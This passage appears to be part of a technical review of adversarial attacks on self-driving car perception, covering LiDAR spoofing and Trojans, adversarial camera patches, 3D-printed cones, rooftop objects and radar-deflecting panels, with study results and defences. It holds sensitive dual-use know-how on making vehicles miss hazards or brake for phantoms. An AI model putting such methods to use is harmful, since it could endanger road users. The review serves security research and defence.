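The near-100 per cent figures count a vehicle as vulnerable if any of the many combinations worked. A real attacker would have to choose one without knowing the outcome, so these are not attack success rates in the usual sense. But the attack needed few points. The smallest successful number averaged below 20 for nearly all models and distances, and 60 points worked almost as well as 200. A random cluster also worked about as well as the outline of a car.

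Defences designed for LiDAR spoofing did little to stop the frustum attack. One of them, CARLO, rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, because a solid car would have blocked them. Few pulses reach the space behind a real car, so a phantom there looks normal. On each model, at least 92 per cent of the frustum attacks that succeeded without CARLO also succeeded with it. CARLO also gives the attacker another way to hide a real car. False points behind the car make it seem transparent, so CARLO deletes it. With 200 false points, this worked more than 40 per cent of the time on cars 50 metres away. Another defence, ShadowCatcher, stopped more phantoms but also rejected most real objects.

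A phantom in a single frame may have no effect on the car, since a tracker ignores detections that don't fit an object's earlier movement. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore tested sequences of false clusters on the kind of tracker the industry uses. In one scene, they added ten clusters over two seconds, each closer to the victim than the last. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, although it was matching the victim's speed. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up and close the gap to the real car. The second case is more dangerous, and it required no phantom in an empty part of the road.

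In a 2025 survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that faking a moving object is more practical than faking one that appears suddenly. They judge it difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. A false object at medium range could still cause hard braking if it moves convincingly, because the prediction step extends its path into the car's.

There is less physical evidence for the frustum attack. In a test on a VLP-16 LiDAR, the team moved a cluster of false points nearer to and farther from a real car, but the victim and the attacking device were both stationary. On a LiDAR with randomised timing, the false points would stay inside the frustum but spread out along it, and might no longer form a cluster. For the test on Apollo, the researchers altered recorded sensor data, ran the software on it offline and replayed its commands in a simulator. The simulated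 car braked hard for a phantom in front of the real vehicle.

### Attacks from inside the LiDAR, and two defences

The Trojan in the later study does not require aiming a laser, so it tests more cleanly how fusion behaves when one sensor's data is entirely false. However, it can change only the distances of the LiDAR's points, not their directions, and it must keep to the sensor's normal data format and timing.

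Besides removing objects, the Trojan could insert a false one, replay earlier scans forwards or backwards, or shift a real object along its frustum. Replaying scans backwards can deceive a fused system because, on a fairly straight road, an object's earlier positions lie in nearly the same direction as its present one, so the old LiDAR points still overlap with the current camera box. In a simulator, this reversed replay made Apollo's camera-and-LiDAR version drive into a stationary car that it otherwise stopped behind, and inserting a false object made it brake hard.

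*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes two defences. The first, a data-asymmetry monitor, corrects a weakness in the way trackers build up confidence. For each object, a tracker keeps a score

*L* = log(*P*/(1 − *P*)),

where *P* is its estimate of the probability that the object is real. A detection that fits the object's expected movement raises the score. If a sensor fails to detect the object, the score changes by log(1 − *p*), a negative number, where *p* is the sensor's usual probability of detecting a real object.

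If the camera normally detects 80 per cent of objects, each miss lowers the score by about 1.6. If each matching LiDAR detection raises it by 2, an object that appears only in the LiDAR data gains about 0.4 per frame. Starting from even odds, the tracker assigns it a 98 per cent probability of being real after ten frames. The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor, here +20 for the LiDAR and −16 for the camera, and marks the object as invalid once the gap exceeds a set threshold.

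This does not help much if the false object lies behind a real one, because the camera's box around the real object then seems to confirm the false one. In the second defence, track-to-track fusion, a network therefore uses context in a single camera image to infer each object's three-dimensional position, including its distance. The system tracks objects separately with the camera and the LiDAR, then compares the two sets of tracks. If the LiDAR places a car at 32 metres and the camera places it at 25, the tracks may be too far apart to match.

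The researchers ran each attack on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. They counted a scene as unsafe if the attack made the car perceive a danger that it did not perceive otherwise.

Share of scenes that became unsafe, in per cent (KITTI / nuScenes):

| Attack | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97 / 100 | 56 / 36 | 25 / 22 | 3 / 2 |
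| Forward replay | 33 / 31 | 44 / 31 | 28 / 17 | 8 / 2 |
| Reverse replay | 36 / 32 | 44 / 23 | 17 / 14 | 14 / 2 |
| Shift along the frustum | 65 / 67 | 60 / 57 | 35 / 41 | 0 / 1 |

Ordinary fusion roughly halved the success rate of false-object attacks but did little against shifts along the frustum. Track-to-track fusion nearly eliminated both. The paper's summary gives success rates below 5 per cent for all attacks with track-to-track fusion, but the detailed results include 8 and 14 per cent for the replays on KITTI. The summary also gives a rate below 20 per cent for false objects with the monitor, but the detailed figures are 25 and 22 per cent.

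These rates cover only phantom objects. Removing a real object cannot make a scene count as unsafe by this measure, because the car then perceives less danger than there is. The number of objects the tracker lost is a better guide to attacks that hide real objects.

Extra objects missed per frame on KITTI:

| Attack | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
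| Object removal | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Reverse replay | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Shift along the frustum | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both defences gave up most of the protection that ordinary fusion had provided against removal attacks. When the camera reports a car and the LiDAR does not, either the camera's car is false or the LiDAR has missed a real one. Both defences treat the object as false and discard it, so they keep only objects that both sensors report. An attacker can therefore hide a hazard by falsifying only one sensor. With only two sensors, no voting rule can withstand both removal and phantom attacks.

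### How much the camera matters

*What Would Trojans Do?* concludes that attacks on the camera alone have little effect on safety, because fusion relies heavily on LiDAR for position. Its main evidence is that random errors of about 100 pixels in the camera's detections hardly changed how well EagerMOT tracked objects, while random errors of only half a metre in the LiDAR's detections made tracking much worse. With LiDAR alone, the tracker's performance was within 8.5 per cent of its performance with both sensors. The designs of two other systems, DeepFusionMOT and JMODT, suggest a similar reliance on LiDAR.

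But random errors are a weak substitute for an attack, because an attacker can choose the error that does the most damage. The study did not include an optimised attack on the camera.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, carried out such attacks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They designed printed patterns, called patches, to make fusion models miss objects, and left the LiDAR data untouched. They attacked six early-fusion camera-and-LiDAR models published between 2021 and 2023, as well as BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. The attacker had complete knowledge of each model.

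In these models too, LiDAR contributes most of the accuracy. BEVFusion-PKU, for example, has a mean average precision (detection accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged over object types) of 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both. Random noise in the images also did much less harm than random noise in the point cloud. By the Trojan study's standard, the camera should have been a poor target.

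Cheng and colleagues first looked for the parts of the image where a disturbance would do the most harm. They used an optimiser that could alter any part of the image to lower the detection scores, with a penalty on the total area altered, so only the most sensitive parts stayed altered. These were mostly the objects in four of the fusion models, but they covered the whole scene, including the road, in the two versions of BEVFusion.

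The team then tested two kinds of patch, adding both digitally to recorded images from nuScenes. One measured 2 by 2.5 metres and lay on the road 7 metres ahead of the car. The other measured 1 by 1 metre and covered about a ninth of the back of a vehicle.

Effect of the patches on detection:

| Model | Accuracy for all objects, no patch | Accuracy, patch on road | Score for target vehicle, no patch | Score, patch on vehicle |
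|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

A patch on the vehicle lowered its average detection score below 0.3, the minimum for counting an object as detected, on every model, although the LiDAR still measured the vehicle correctly. LiDAR helped less than one might expect, since the patch lowered the score by 79 per cent on average for the fusion models and by 90 per cent for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

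A patch on the road affected only the two versions of BEVFusion, making them miss objects it did not touch. For pedestrians, the accuracy of BEVFusion-PKU fell from 0.990 to 0.242. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the network that processes the images. BEVFusion uses a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, while most of the other models use a convolutional network, which mainly processes small neighbourhoods. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. This would limit how far the effect spreads, but a patch on the object itself would probably still work, as it did on the other models.

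The tests cover few situations, since each kind of patch was designed on the first half of the frames from one recorded scene and tested on the second half. The road patch also worked only at close range. In a test with a larger patch, BEVFusion-PKU lost 59 to 71 per cent of its accuracy at 7 to 9 metres but almost none at 10. A car approaching at speed would have time to detect the pedestrians before it got that close, so the patch is more of a threat to a car that is moving slowly or about to pull away. The vehicle patch worked from farther away, lowering the target's score from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 metres in simulation.

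In a physical test, the team photographed three people on a closed road with and without a printed road patch. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs, in which the people stood about where the pedestrians were in the original LiDAR data. The patch reduced the average detection score from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that a printed patch can still work when photographed, but the test did not use a vehicle with both a camera and LiDAR.

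### Why the two studies disagree

The type of fusion accounts for part of the difference. EagerMOT receives finished detections from the camera. A patch can remove a box from that list or add one, but it cannot alter what the LiDAR's detector reports. An early-fusion network mixes image and LiDAR features before it detects anything. In a much simplified version, it calculates evidence for an object as

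*c* = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*,

where *a* comes from the camera and *b* from the LiDAR, and reports an object if *c* is above 0.5. A real car normally gives *a* = *b* = 1, so *c* is 1. If a patch lowers *a* to −2, *c* falls to 0.4 and the network misses the car, although the LiDAR's evidence is intact and has four times the weight. A low weight protects the system only if something also limits how far the attacker can push *a*.

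The example also shows why random noise is misleading. Noise raises *a* as often as it lowers it, and seldom brings it as low as −2, whereas a white-box attacker uses knowledge of the model to calculate which changes to the image lower *a* most. Cheng and colleagues had this knowledge, so their results don't show how well an attacker without it would do. The frustum attack succeeded without any knowledge of the models, so LiDAR is easier to attack in that respect. However, attacking it requires a laser or access to the sensor, while a camera attack requires only a printed patch.

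The studies measured different kinds of harm. Cheng and colleagues counted detections frame by frame and did not test whether a car would crash. They note that Apollo and Autoware, the main open-source driving systems, use late fusion, so their results do not carry over directly. The Trojan study followed errors through to tracking and, for LiDAR attacks, to the car's assessment of danger. Neither study tested an optimised patch against a late-fusion tracker. That test would be the most direct way to find out how safe such systems are from camera attacks.

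### Redundancy depends on weighting

For random errors, a system should trust its more accurate sensor more. If the LiDAR's distance *d*ₗ has a typical error of σₗ and the camera's distance *d*꜀ a typical error of σ꜀, and the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average is

*d* = (*d*ₗ/σₗ² + *d*꜀/σ꜀²) / (1/σₗ² + 1/σ꜀²).

If the typical error is 0.1 metres for the LiDAR and 4 metres for a distance estimated from one camera image, the LiDAR receives 1,600 times the camera's weight, so the system estimates distance almost as if it had only the LiDAR. An attacker who shifts the LiDAR's distance by 7 metres shifts the combined distance by almost exactly 7 metres, while the same shift in the camera's distance changes the result by less than half a centimetre.

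Equal weights would halve the position error caused by a false LiDAR reading, but they would also raise the typical error in ordinary driving from 0.1 to 2 metres, which is too large to accept. The camera could instead be used to check the LiDAR, but its typical error of 4 metres is too large for it to reliably detect a 7-metre shift. An alarm set at three times that error would go off only when the two sensors disagreed by at least 12 metres. Track-to-track fusion therefore depends on how accurately the camera can measure distance.

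A camera and LiDAR may be redundant for detecting a car but not for measuring its distance. The camera can confirm that there is a car in a certain direction, so fusion resists a false car in an empty part of the image. But the camera gives much weaker evidence of how far away the car is, and the frustum attack exploits this weakness. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat an attack on one sensor as carrying through to the rest of the system only if its error dominates the fused result. In late fusion, this condition usually favours an attack on LiDAR. In early fusion, a sensor with little influence in normal driving can still dominate if an attacker can produce extreme features.

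A radar measures distance directly, so it could provide stronger evidence against a false LiDAR distance than a camera can, if the software gave the radar data enough weight. Developers can also train a network not to depend on any single source, an approach that *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) tests with three or more sources.

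## When one attack misleads several kinds of sensor

In the attacks on fused systems so far, at least one sensor still supplied correct data, and better software could in principle have used it. An attacker who misleads every sensor at once removes that possibility. The attacker can place a single physical object where all the sensors observe it, or send each sensor its own false signal and make the signals agree.

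### How one object affects different physics

An object's shape determines where its LiDAR points lie. If a patch of its surface moves 2 centimetres towards the sensor, the point measured there moves 2 centimetres too. Changing the shape also alters the camera image, because a matt surface gets darker as it turns away from the light. A patch tilted 70 degrees away from the sun is about a third darker than one tilted 60 degrees. Colour affects the image much more than shape does, but barely changes the distance a LiDAR measures.

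What a radar detects depends mostly on an object's material and angle. Metal reflects almost all of a radar's waves, and a smooth sheet reflects them in one direction, like a mirror. Tilting the sheet by 10 degrees turns the reflection by 20 degrees, so it passes 3.6 metres to the side of a radar 10 metres away.

To find an object that works on all the sensors, an attacker can extend the search for an adversarial pattern to several modalities. Let *o*₀ be an ordinary object, *o* an altered version and *t* a viewing condition. The attacker looks for the *o* that minimises

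*J*(*o*) = Eₜ[Σₘ *sₘ*(*Rₘ*(*o*, *t*))], with |*o* − *o*₀| ≤ ε and size(*o*) ≤ *B*.

Here *m* runs over the modalities, *Rₘ*(*o*, *t*) is the data that sensor *m* would record, and *sₘ* is its detector's score for the object. The limit ε keeps the shape close to the original, and *B* keeps the object small enough to make and place. The same *o* appears in every term, so a dent that lowers the camera's score doesn't help the attacker if it raises the LiDAR's score by more. Using the same *o* also keeps the simulated data realistic, because changing pixels and LiDAR points separately might produce a combination that no real object could.

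The sum suits late fusion, where each detector has its own score, whereas early fusion has only one score to lower. If every detector misses the object, no merging rule can recover it. But a low sum doesn't guarantee that every detector misses. With a threshold of 0.5, one detector still reports an object scored 0.1 and 0.6, while both miss an object scored 0.4 and 0.4, even though its sum is higher.

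### A traffic cone that camera and LiDAR both miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) were the first to attack camera-and-LiDAR fusion in driving software this way. They changed only the shape of their objects, because odd colours would attract attention, while a traffic cone with a few dents just looks worn.

The main difficulty was the LiDAR detector's preprocessing, which divides space into cells and calculates features such as the number of points in each. A point is either inside a cell or outside it. A small change of shape therefore usually leaves the count as it was, which gives an optimiser no indication of which way to go. The team replaced the sudden jump with a steep but smooth curve. Along one direction, a point at distance *u* from the centre of a cell of width *L* counts as

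*p*(*u*) = ½ [1 − tanh(μ(|*u*| − *L*/2))],

which is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside. The larger μ is, the steeper the change at the edge. Every small movement of the surface now changes the calculated features slightly, so the optimiser can follow the slope.

This step accounted for most of the attack's success. Random dents of similar average size hid a cone from both detectors in 8 per cent of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which tries out shapes without using slopes, hid it in 9 per cent after testing 2,000 candidates per scene. The full method hid it in 100 per cent after testing 1,000.

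The team tested the attack on four pairs of detectors from Apollo and Autoware, each with one LiDAR detector and one camera detector. For every type of object, they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the ordinary version. They then rendered the altered version into the data 7 metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. Both detectors missed the cone and a bench in all 100 scenes, and a child's toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the pair. Because these counts include only scenes where both detectors missed the object, the result holds for any rule that merges their reports.

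These objects differed from the originals by at most 2 centimetres in each direction. With a limit of 1 centimetre, the cone still fooled the detectors in 93 per cent of scenes, and with half a centimetre in 76 per cent. The 105 people surveyed found the altered cone about as innocent as a normal one. Optimising the cone over many positions raised its average success rate from about 80 to over 95 per cent at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, but toy cars designed for one pair of detectors also fooled another pair in about 75 per cent of cases.

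In a simulator, Apollo drove into the altered cone at 30 km/h in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Every run used the same single-lane road, so the results are better evidence that the attack works reliably in that situation than that it works in others. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone is rarely dangerous, so the harm depends on what the attacker makes the object from or what hazard it is meant to mark.

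The physical evidence is more limited. The team printed an altered cube 75 centimetres wide and drove around it with a LiDAR on a real car. An older Apollo detector found the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. They tested the camera and LiDAR together only on a model road at a scale of 1 to 6.67, using a phone camera and a VLP-16 LiDAR. At 20 positions, the detectors found an ordinary model cone 19 times and the altered one twice. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, too close for a car at 25 mph to stop. The danger in traffic depends on whether the detectors keep missing the cone throughout the approach, and the only evidence on this for camera and LiDAR together comes from rendered data and the simulator.

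Cao and colleagues also tried some defences. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the cone's success rate to 66 per cent without harming normal detection, and retraining one camera detector on altered benches reduced the benches' success rate to 69 per cent. An attacker who adapted to these defences would probably succeed more often. The team suggested adding radar or sensors at other angles but tested neither, and noted that radar data also depend on an object's shape.

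### An object that hides the vehicle under it

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an object to sit on a vehicle's roof like luggage and make a detector miss the whole vehicle. They optimised its shape and colours together, allowing it to extend up to 0.8 metres from its centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically.

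Their target was MMF, an early-fusion detector that projects image features into three dimensions and combines them with LiDAR features. For each candidate box *b* near the vehicle, the attack lowers the sum of

−*overlap*(*b*, *b\**) × log(1 − *score*(*b*)),

where *b\** is the vehicle's true box. The logarithm concentrates the effort on confident detections. With full overlap, a box with a score of 0.9 contributes 2.3 to the sum and one with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.7. Suppressing a single box would not be enough, because the detector could report the vehicle through another that overlaps it almost as well.

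The team used one object design per dataset, rendering it onto 12,284 vehicles in KITTI and 77,818 in XENITH, a dataset from North American cities. They also optimised objects against only one of the detector's two inputs, although the objects still appeared in both.

Share of previously detected vehicles that the object hid, in per cent:

| Detector | Input the design targeted | KITTI | XENITH |
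|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 32 | 24 |
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random shape and colours) | 6 | 5 |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8 | 10 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26 | 43 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 33 | 43 |

The camera protected the system well against an object designed to mislead only the LiDAR. But an attack on both inputs hid as many vehicles on KITTI as an attack on a LiDAR-only system, and many more on XENITH. Most of the effect came through the image, and on XENITH targeting the LiDAR as well added almost nothing. Printed patches also misled other early-fusion models through the camera alone.

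The rates are much lower than for the traffic cone, but the task was harder. Cao and colleagues optimised each object for a known stretch of road, whereas this object had to work on any vehicle in any scene, with most of the vehicle still visible. The scoring makes the attack seem somewhat stronger than it was, because a vehicle counted as hidden if no box overlapped it by at least 70 per cent, so some "hidden" vehicles may only have received a badly placed box.

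The attack's success also depended on the dataset used to optimise the object. An object optimised on KITTI hid 14 per cent of vehicles in XENITH, and one optimised on XENITH hid 13 per cent in KITTI. Both rates are more than twice the rate for random objects but less than half the rate on the dataset each object was optimised on. The study was done entirely in simulation, and its rendering left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials.

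In 12 per cent of attacks on XENITH, the rooftop object created phantoms far from itself. MMF gives each LiDAR point the image features from the pixel where the point lands. An error of a few pixels can attach the object's features to a point on a wall far behind it. Tu and colleagues retrained the detector on attacked scenes and added a step that removes noise from the image features. The share of hidden vehicles fell from 43 to below 4 per cent, but the share of attacks with phantoms fell only to 7.5 per cent. They attribute the remaining phantoms to faulty matching of pixels to points, which retraining does not correct. They caution that the retrained detector may not resist other kinds of attack.

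### Two small objects against three kinds of sensor

Neither study included radar, which can still detect a car when the camera and LiDAR do not. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to all three sensors. The attack uses small flat panels with a colour pattern and a smooth metal surface. Drones, for example, could hold them near the vehicle the attacker wants to hide. The pattern misleads the camera's detector, and the panels add LiDAR points or block the real ones.

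The metal surface deflects part of the radar's signal before it reaches the vehicle, so the vehicle returns a weaker echo. The panels do not have to cover the vehicle completely. If the radar's detection threshold is 4 and the vehicle's echo has strength 12, the vehicle disappears from the radar's output once the panels remove a little over two thirds of its echo. Unlike the attack in *MadRadar*, which raised the threshold, this attack needs no transmitter.

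The attacker must choose the number of panels and their sizes, colours, positions and angles. More and larger panels hide the vehicle better but cost more and are easier to notice, so the search balances these effects. Ordinary optimisation cannot handle all these choices at once, so the team split the search into two steps.

Two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from the sensor-fusion system on a real self-driving testbed. Tests with Apollo indicated that the attack could lead to a collision. The testbed result is the strongest physical evidence that adding a third kind of sensor does not by itself stop an attack that uses a single type of object.

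Zhu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, one who knows the whole fusion system, can collect similar sensor data in advance, and chooses the road, the background, the weather and the vehicle to hide. They argue that such an attacker needs only one success in one chosen place, which is fair for someone staging a crash. But a result under these conditions is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on an arbitrary road.

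They also propose a way to estimate how much each sensor contributes to the fused decision. If a system turns out to rely on only one or two of its three sensors, an attacker may not have to mislead the rest.

### False signals that agree

An attacker could also use a separate false signal for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared pattern that the camera interprets as an object while injecting matching points into the LiDAR data. The false LiDAR points would then line up with the false object in the image, and an early-fusion system would combine the two as if they belonged together.

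The test used 400 scenes from KITTI, half with a phantom car and half with a phantom pedestrian, at distances of 20 to 40 metres. A phantom counted as detected if the detector gave it the right class with a confidence above 0.5 and placed it where the attacker wanted. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes, or 85.5 per cent, with rates of 88 per cent for cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians. The average confidence was 0.75 for cars but only 0.56 for pedestrians, so a slightly higher threshold would probably have removed many of the phantom pedestrians.

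Khan and Hasan simulated the attack by editing image patches and LiDAR points directly into the recordings, which assumes that both physical attacks have already worked perfectly. They took the phantoms' shapes from real cars and pedestrians elsewhere in KITTI, so the success rate may mostly reflect how often the detector recognises a realistic object.

They also did not run the same scenes with only one sensor's data altered, so it is unclear how much the agreement between sensors contributed. Their system uses PointPillars, originally a LiDAR detector, and false LiDAR points alone can make such detectors report a car. Some fusion models, however, mostly reject false cars that have no match in the image, and the experiment does not show which pattern this system follows.

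The result also concerns only phantoms. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to remove the evidence of a real person from both sensors, which adding matching false data does not do. The experiment does not show whether coordinated signals could hide a hazard.

### What each further sensor costs the attacker

An attacker who uses a single object needs almost no effort to time the attack, because all the sensors observe the object at the same moment. The effort goes into designing the object, which has to mislead another detector for each modality added. In the three studies that used objects, the attacker had full knowledge of all the detectors. Adding LiDAR to a camera attack means controlling the object's shape as well as its colour, and adding radar means controlling its material and angle. The attacker also needs an opportunity to leave the object in the road, fix it to a vehicle or hold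 it in place nearby.

The panels have the strictest alignment requirements. For the radar, a panel only has to reflect the signal away from the receiver, so its angle can vary somewhat. But the same panel must also show the camera the right pattern and affect the right LiDAR points as the victim's car approaches and every angle changes.

Separate signals require more access and much more precise coordination. The attacker needs a device for each kind of sensor, a clear line of sight to both, and a good estimate of how the car's camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other. An error of half a degree in that estimate moves the false LiDAR points 26 centimetres to the side at a distance of 30 metres. The points would still overlap well with the image of a car 1.8 metres wide, but only partly with that of a pedestrian half a metre wide.

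The signals must also reach the software in the same fusion cycle. In their survey of 48 studies, Khan and colleagues put the timing tolerance at about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so the attacker has to keep correcting both signals.

Misleading several sensors at once is even harder to sustain over time. A signal that misleads one sensor in 80 per cent of frames does so for ten frames in a row about 11 per cent of the time, assuming that frames are independent. Three separate signals with that success rate would all succeed for ten frames in a row only 0.12 per cent of the time. When a single object is used to mislead all the sensors, success on one tends to coincide with success on the others, so the odds don't fall as steeply. Zhu and colleagues consider it almost impossible to synchronise existing attacks on camera, LiDAR and radar for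 long enough.

Sensor hardware makes it harder to fool a camera and a LiDAR together. Cameras in cars usually have filters that block much of the infrared light, and a projection strong enough to get through may saturate the image and lower the detector's confidence. An attacker has to predict when a LiDAR fires to inject a realistic false object with a laser, and many newer models make that timing unpredictable. An attacker who only wants to create a phantom object could use the frustum attack, which does not require fooling the camera because a real car already supplies the matching image.

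Researchers have rarely tested joint attacks. Of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey, which covers work from 2019 to 2025, only seven attacked fused systems. Khan and colleagues name just four that misled several sensors together. Their table lists one of these as an attack on LiDAR alone, so they probably meant the rooftop study by Tu and colleagues instead. Another concerns how a car estimates its position. That leaves the three studies with physical objects as the survey's only joint attacks on obstacle detection. By the survey's classification, none of the 48 studies sent coordinated false signals to different kinds of sensor to hide an obstacle.

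Khan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how complex the experiments are. Synchronising attacks on several sensors requires expensive hardware, advanced simulators or access to commercial fusion software that companies rarely share. Existing simulators do not model such attacks realistically, and tests on real roads need a closed track and an instrumented car. Few research groups have expertise in lasers, radar and machine learning at once. The survey also found that papers on single-sensor attacks often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack. The lack of demonstrated attacks is therefore weak evidence that fused systems are safe from them.

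An attacker may not have to reach every sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares eight ways of disturbing camera images with three ways of disturbing radar data, on five fusion designs. Even moderate image disturbances severely degraded object detection and depth estimation, while the radar disturbances did much less harm, particularly to object detection. Part of the difference may come from the choice of disturbances, since stronger attacks on radar exist. But when a system detects objects mainly through its camera, adding radar makes it harder to attack only if the software can rely on the radar when the image is misleading.

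## When redundant sensors share a weakness

A manufacturer can add redundancy with a second sensor of the same kind or a different kind. A second LiDAR helps if the first one breaks or an attacker aims a device at it, but fog or a mirror in the road can affect both. A radar avoids many of those problems because it uses radio waves instead of light. But sensors of different kinds can still fail together if they depend on the same clock, position estimate or software. An attacker who falsifies that shared input may not need to attack the sensors themselves.

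### Several LiDARs on one car

Most experiments on hiding objects from LiDAR used a single sensor, although many self-driving cars carry several with overlapping fields of view. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the extra sensors help. In a simulation of a Tokyo district, they equipped a car running Autoware with one, two or three VLP-16 LiDARs. They stacked the two LiDARs about 7 centimetres apart in the two-sensor version, and placed the outer two 55 centimetres to either side of the central one in the three-sensor version.

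Autoware merges the point clouds from all its LiDARs before it searches for objects, so if an attack leaves a gap in one sensor's scan, points from the others can fill it.

The team applied two attacks to the data from 3,115 scenes. The Physical Removal Attack deleted every point in a sector up to 40 degrees wide. The Object Removal Attack moved up to 400 of an object's points one to three metres farther back, so that they no longer formed its shape. Both attacks changed only the central LiDAR's data, even when the car had three LiDARs.

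Reduction in attack success compared with a single LiDAR, at the strongest setting, in per cent:

| Attack | Vehicles, two LiDARs | Vehicles, three LiDARs | Pedestrians, two LiDARs | Pedestrians, three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Removal Attack | 75 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Physical Removal Attack | 65 | 83 | 55 | 75 |

These are relative reductions. If an attack hid 60 of 100 vehicles from a car with one LiDAR, a reduction of 83 per cent would leave about 10 hidden. The pedestrian figures mean little, because with one LiDAR the detector found fewer than 5 per cent of pedestrians even without an attack.

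The vehicle results are more convincing, though not fully consistent. With one LiDAR, the detector found about 30 per cent of vehicles under the strongest Object Removal Attack; with two or three, it found more than 99 per cent. At that detection rate, almost no attacks could have succeeded, yet a 75 or 83 per cent reduction in successful attacks implies that a fair number still did. The extra sensors clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

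Lee and colleagues did not test an attack on several LiDARs at once, but they expect that an attacker would need a separate device for every sensor that can see the object. One device may be enough, though, for identical sensors 7 centimetres apart, since a slightly wider beam would reach both. Matching each sensor's firing schedule would still be difficult, but high-frequency removal doesn't require this, so one beam might disrupt both LiDARs if they use the same wavelength. Placing the sensors farther apart or choosing different wavelengths would make such an attack harder.

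Merging the point clouds, like the "any" rule, does little against phantoms, because false points from one LiDAR stay in the merged cloud. The detector may then report an object where the other LiDARs recorded nothing.

### Motion sensors with different resonances

Some drones carry two or three sets of gyroscopes and accelerometers. A typical small gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass. When the drone turns, the mass moves sideways, and the sensor converts that movement into a rate of rotation. Sound near the mass's resonant frequency can falsify this reading.

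Two gyroscopes of the same model resonate at nearly the same frequency, so one tone may disturb both. If the drone carries different models, a tone that disturbs one may leave the other almost unaffected. The software can then detect that their readings differ, but not which one is wrong.

Gyroscopes with different resonant frequencies still provide less protection than sensors that work on different physical principles, because an attacker can play several tones through one loudspeaker and reach every gyroscope on a drone. A camera that estimates rotation from image movement does not share their resonances, but it is usually too slow to replace a gyroscope in the fastest control loops, and strong vibration can blur its images.

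### Satellite positions in a LiDAR scan

A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 metres during a 50-millisecond LiDAR scan, so the LiDAR records the first and last points from different places. The software corrects for this by adding the car's estimated movement since the start of the scan to each measured position. If the LiDAR measures a wall 20 metres ahead after the car has moved 1 metre, the wall was 21 metres ahead when the scan began. If the movement estimate is 10 centimetres too high, the software places the wall at 21.1 metres.

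That estimate often combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors and with landmarks that the LiDAR or cameras recognise. Li, Wen and colleagues point out in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) that obstacle detection therefore depends partly on satellite signals. An attacker who falsifies the car's trajectory during a scan can distort the shapes in the point cloud without sending any light to the LiDAR.

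The researchers expected a car's software to filter out position errors of several metres, so they tested errors of at most 10 centimetres. Scans in the nuScenes dataset are already corrected for the car's movement. The team reversed this correction, then reapplied it using false trajectories optimised to make PointRCNN, a LiDAR detector, miss cars. They also tested the same trajectories on a second detector, PointPillar++, without using any knowledge of its internals.

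Average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100 (the two detectors were scored by different rules):

| Error in the trajectory | PointRCNN, easy cars | PointPillar++, cars | PointPillar++, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Random position errors | 17.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Optimised position errors | 11.7 | 57.7 | 26.9 |
| Optimised position errors along a smooth curve | 12.5 | 57.9 | 26.9 |
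| Optimised orientation errors | 2.4 | 47.7 | 21.1 |
| Optimised position and orientation errors | 0.2 | 45.0 | 18.6 |

Detection of pedestrians worsened more than detection of cars, probably because pedestrians have fewer LiDAR points. Orientation errors degraded detection more than position errors did, which makes sense because their effect grows with distance. The limit on orientation errors was roughly half a degree, enough to move a point 30 metres away by about 30 centimetres.

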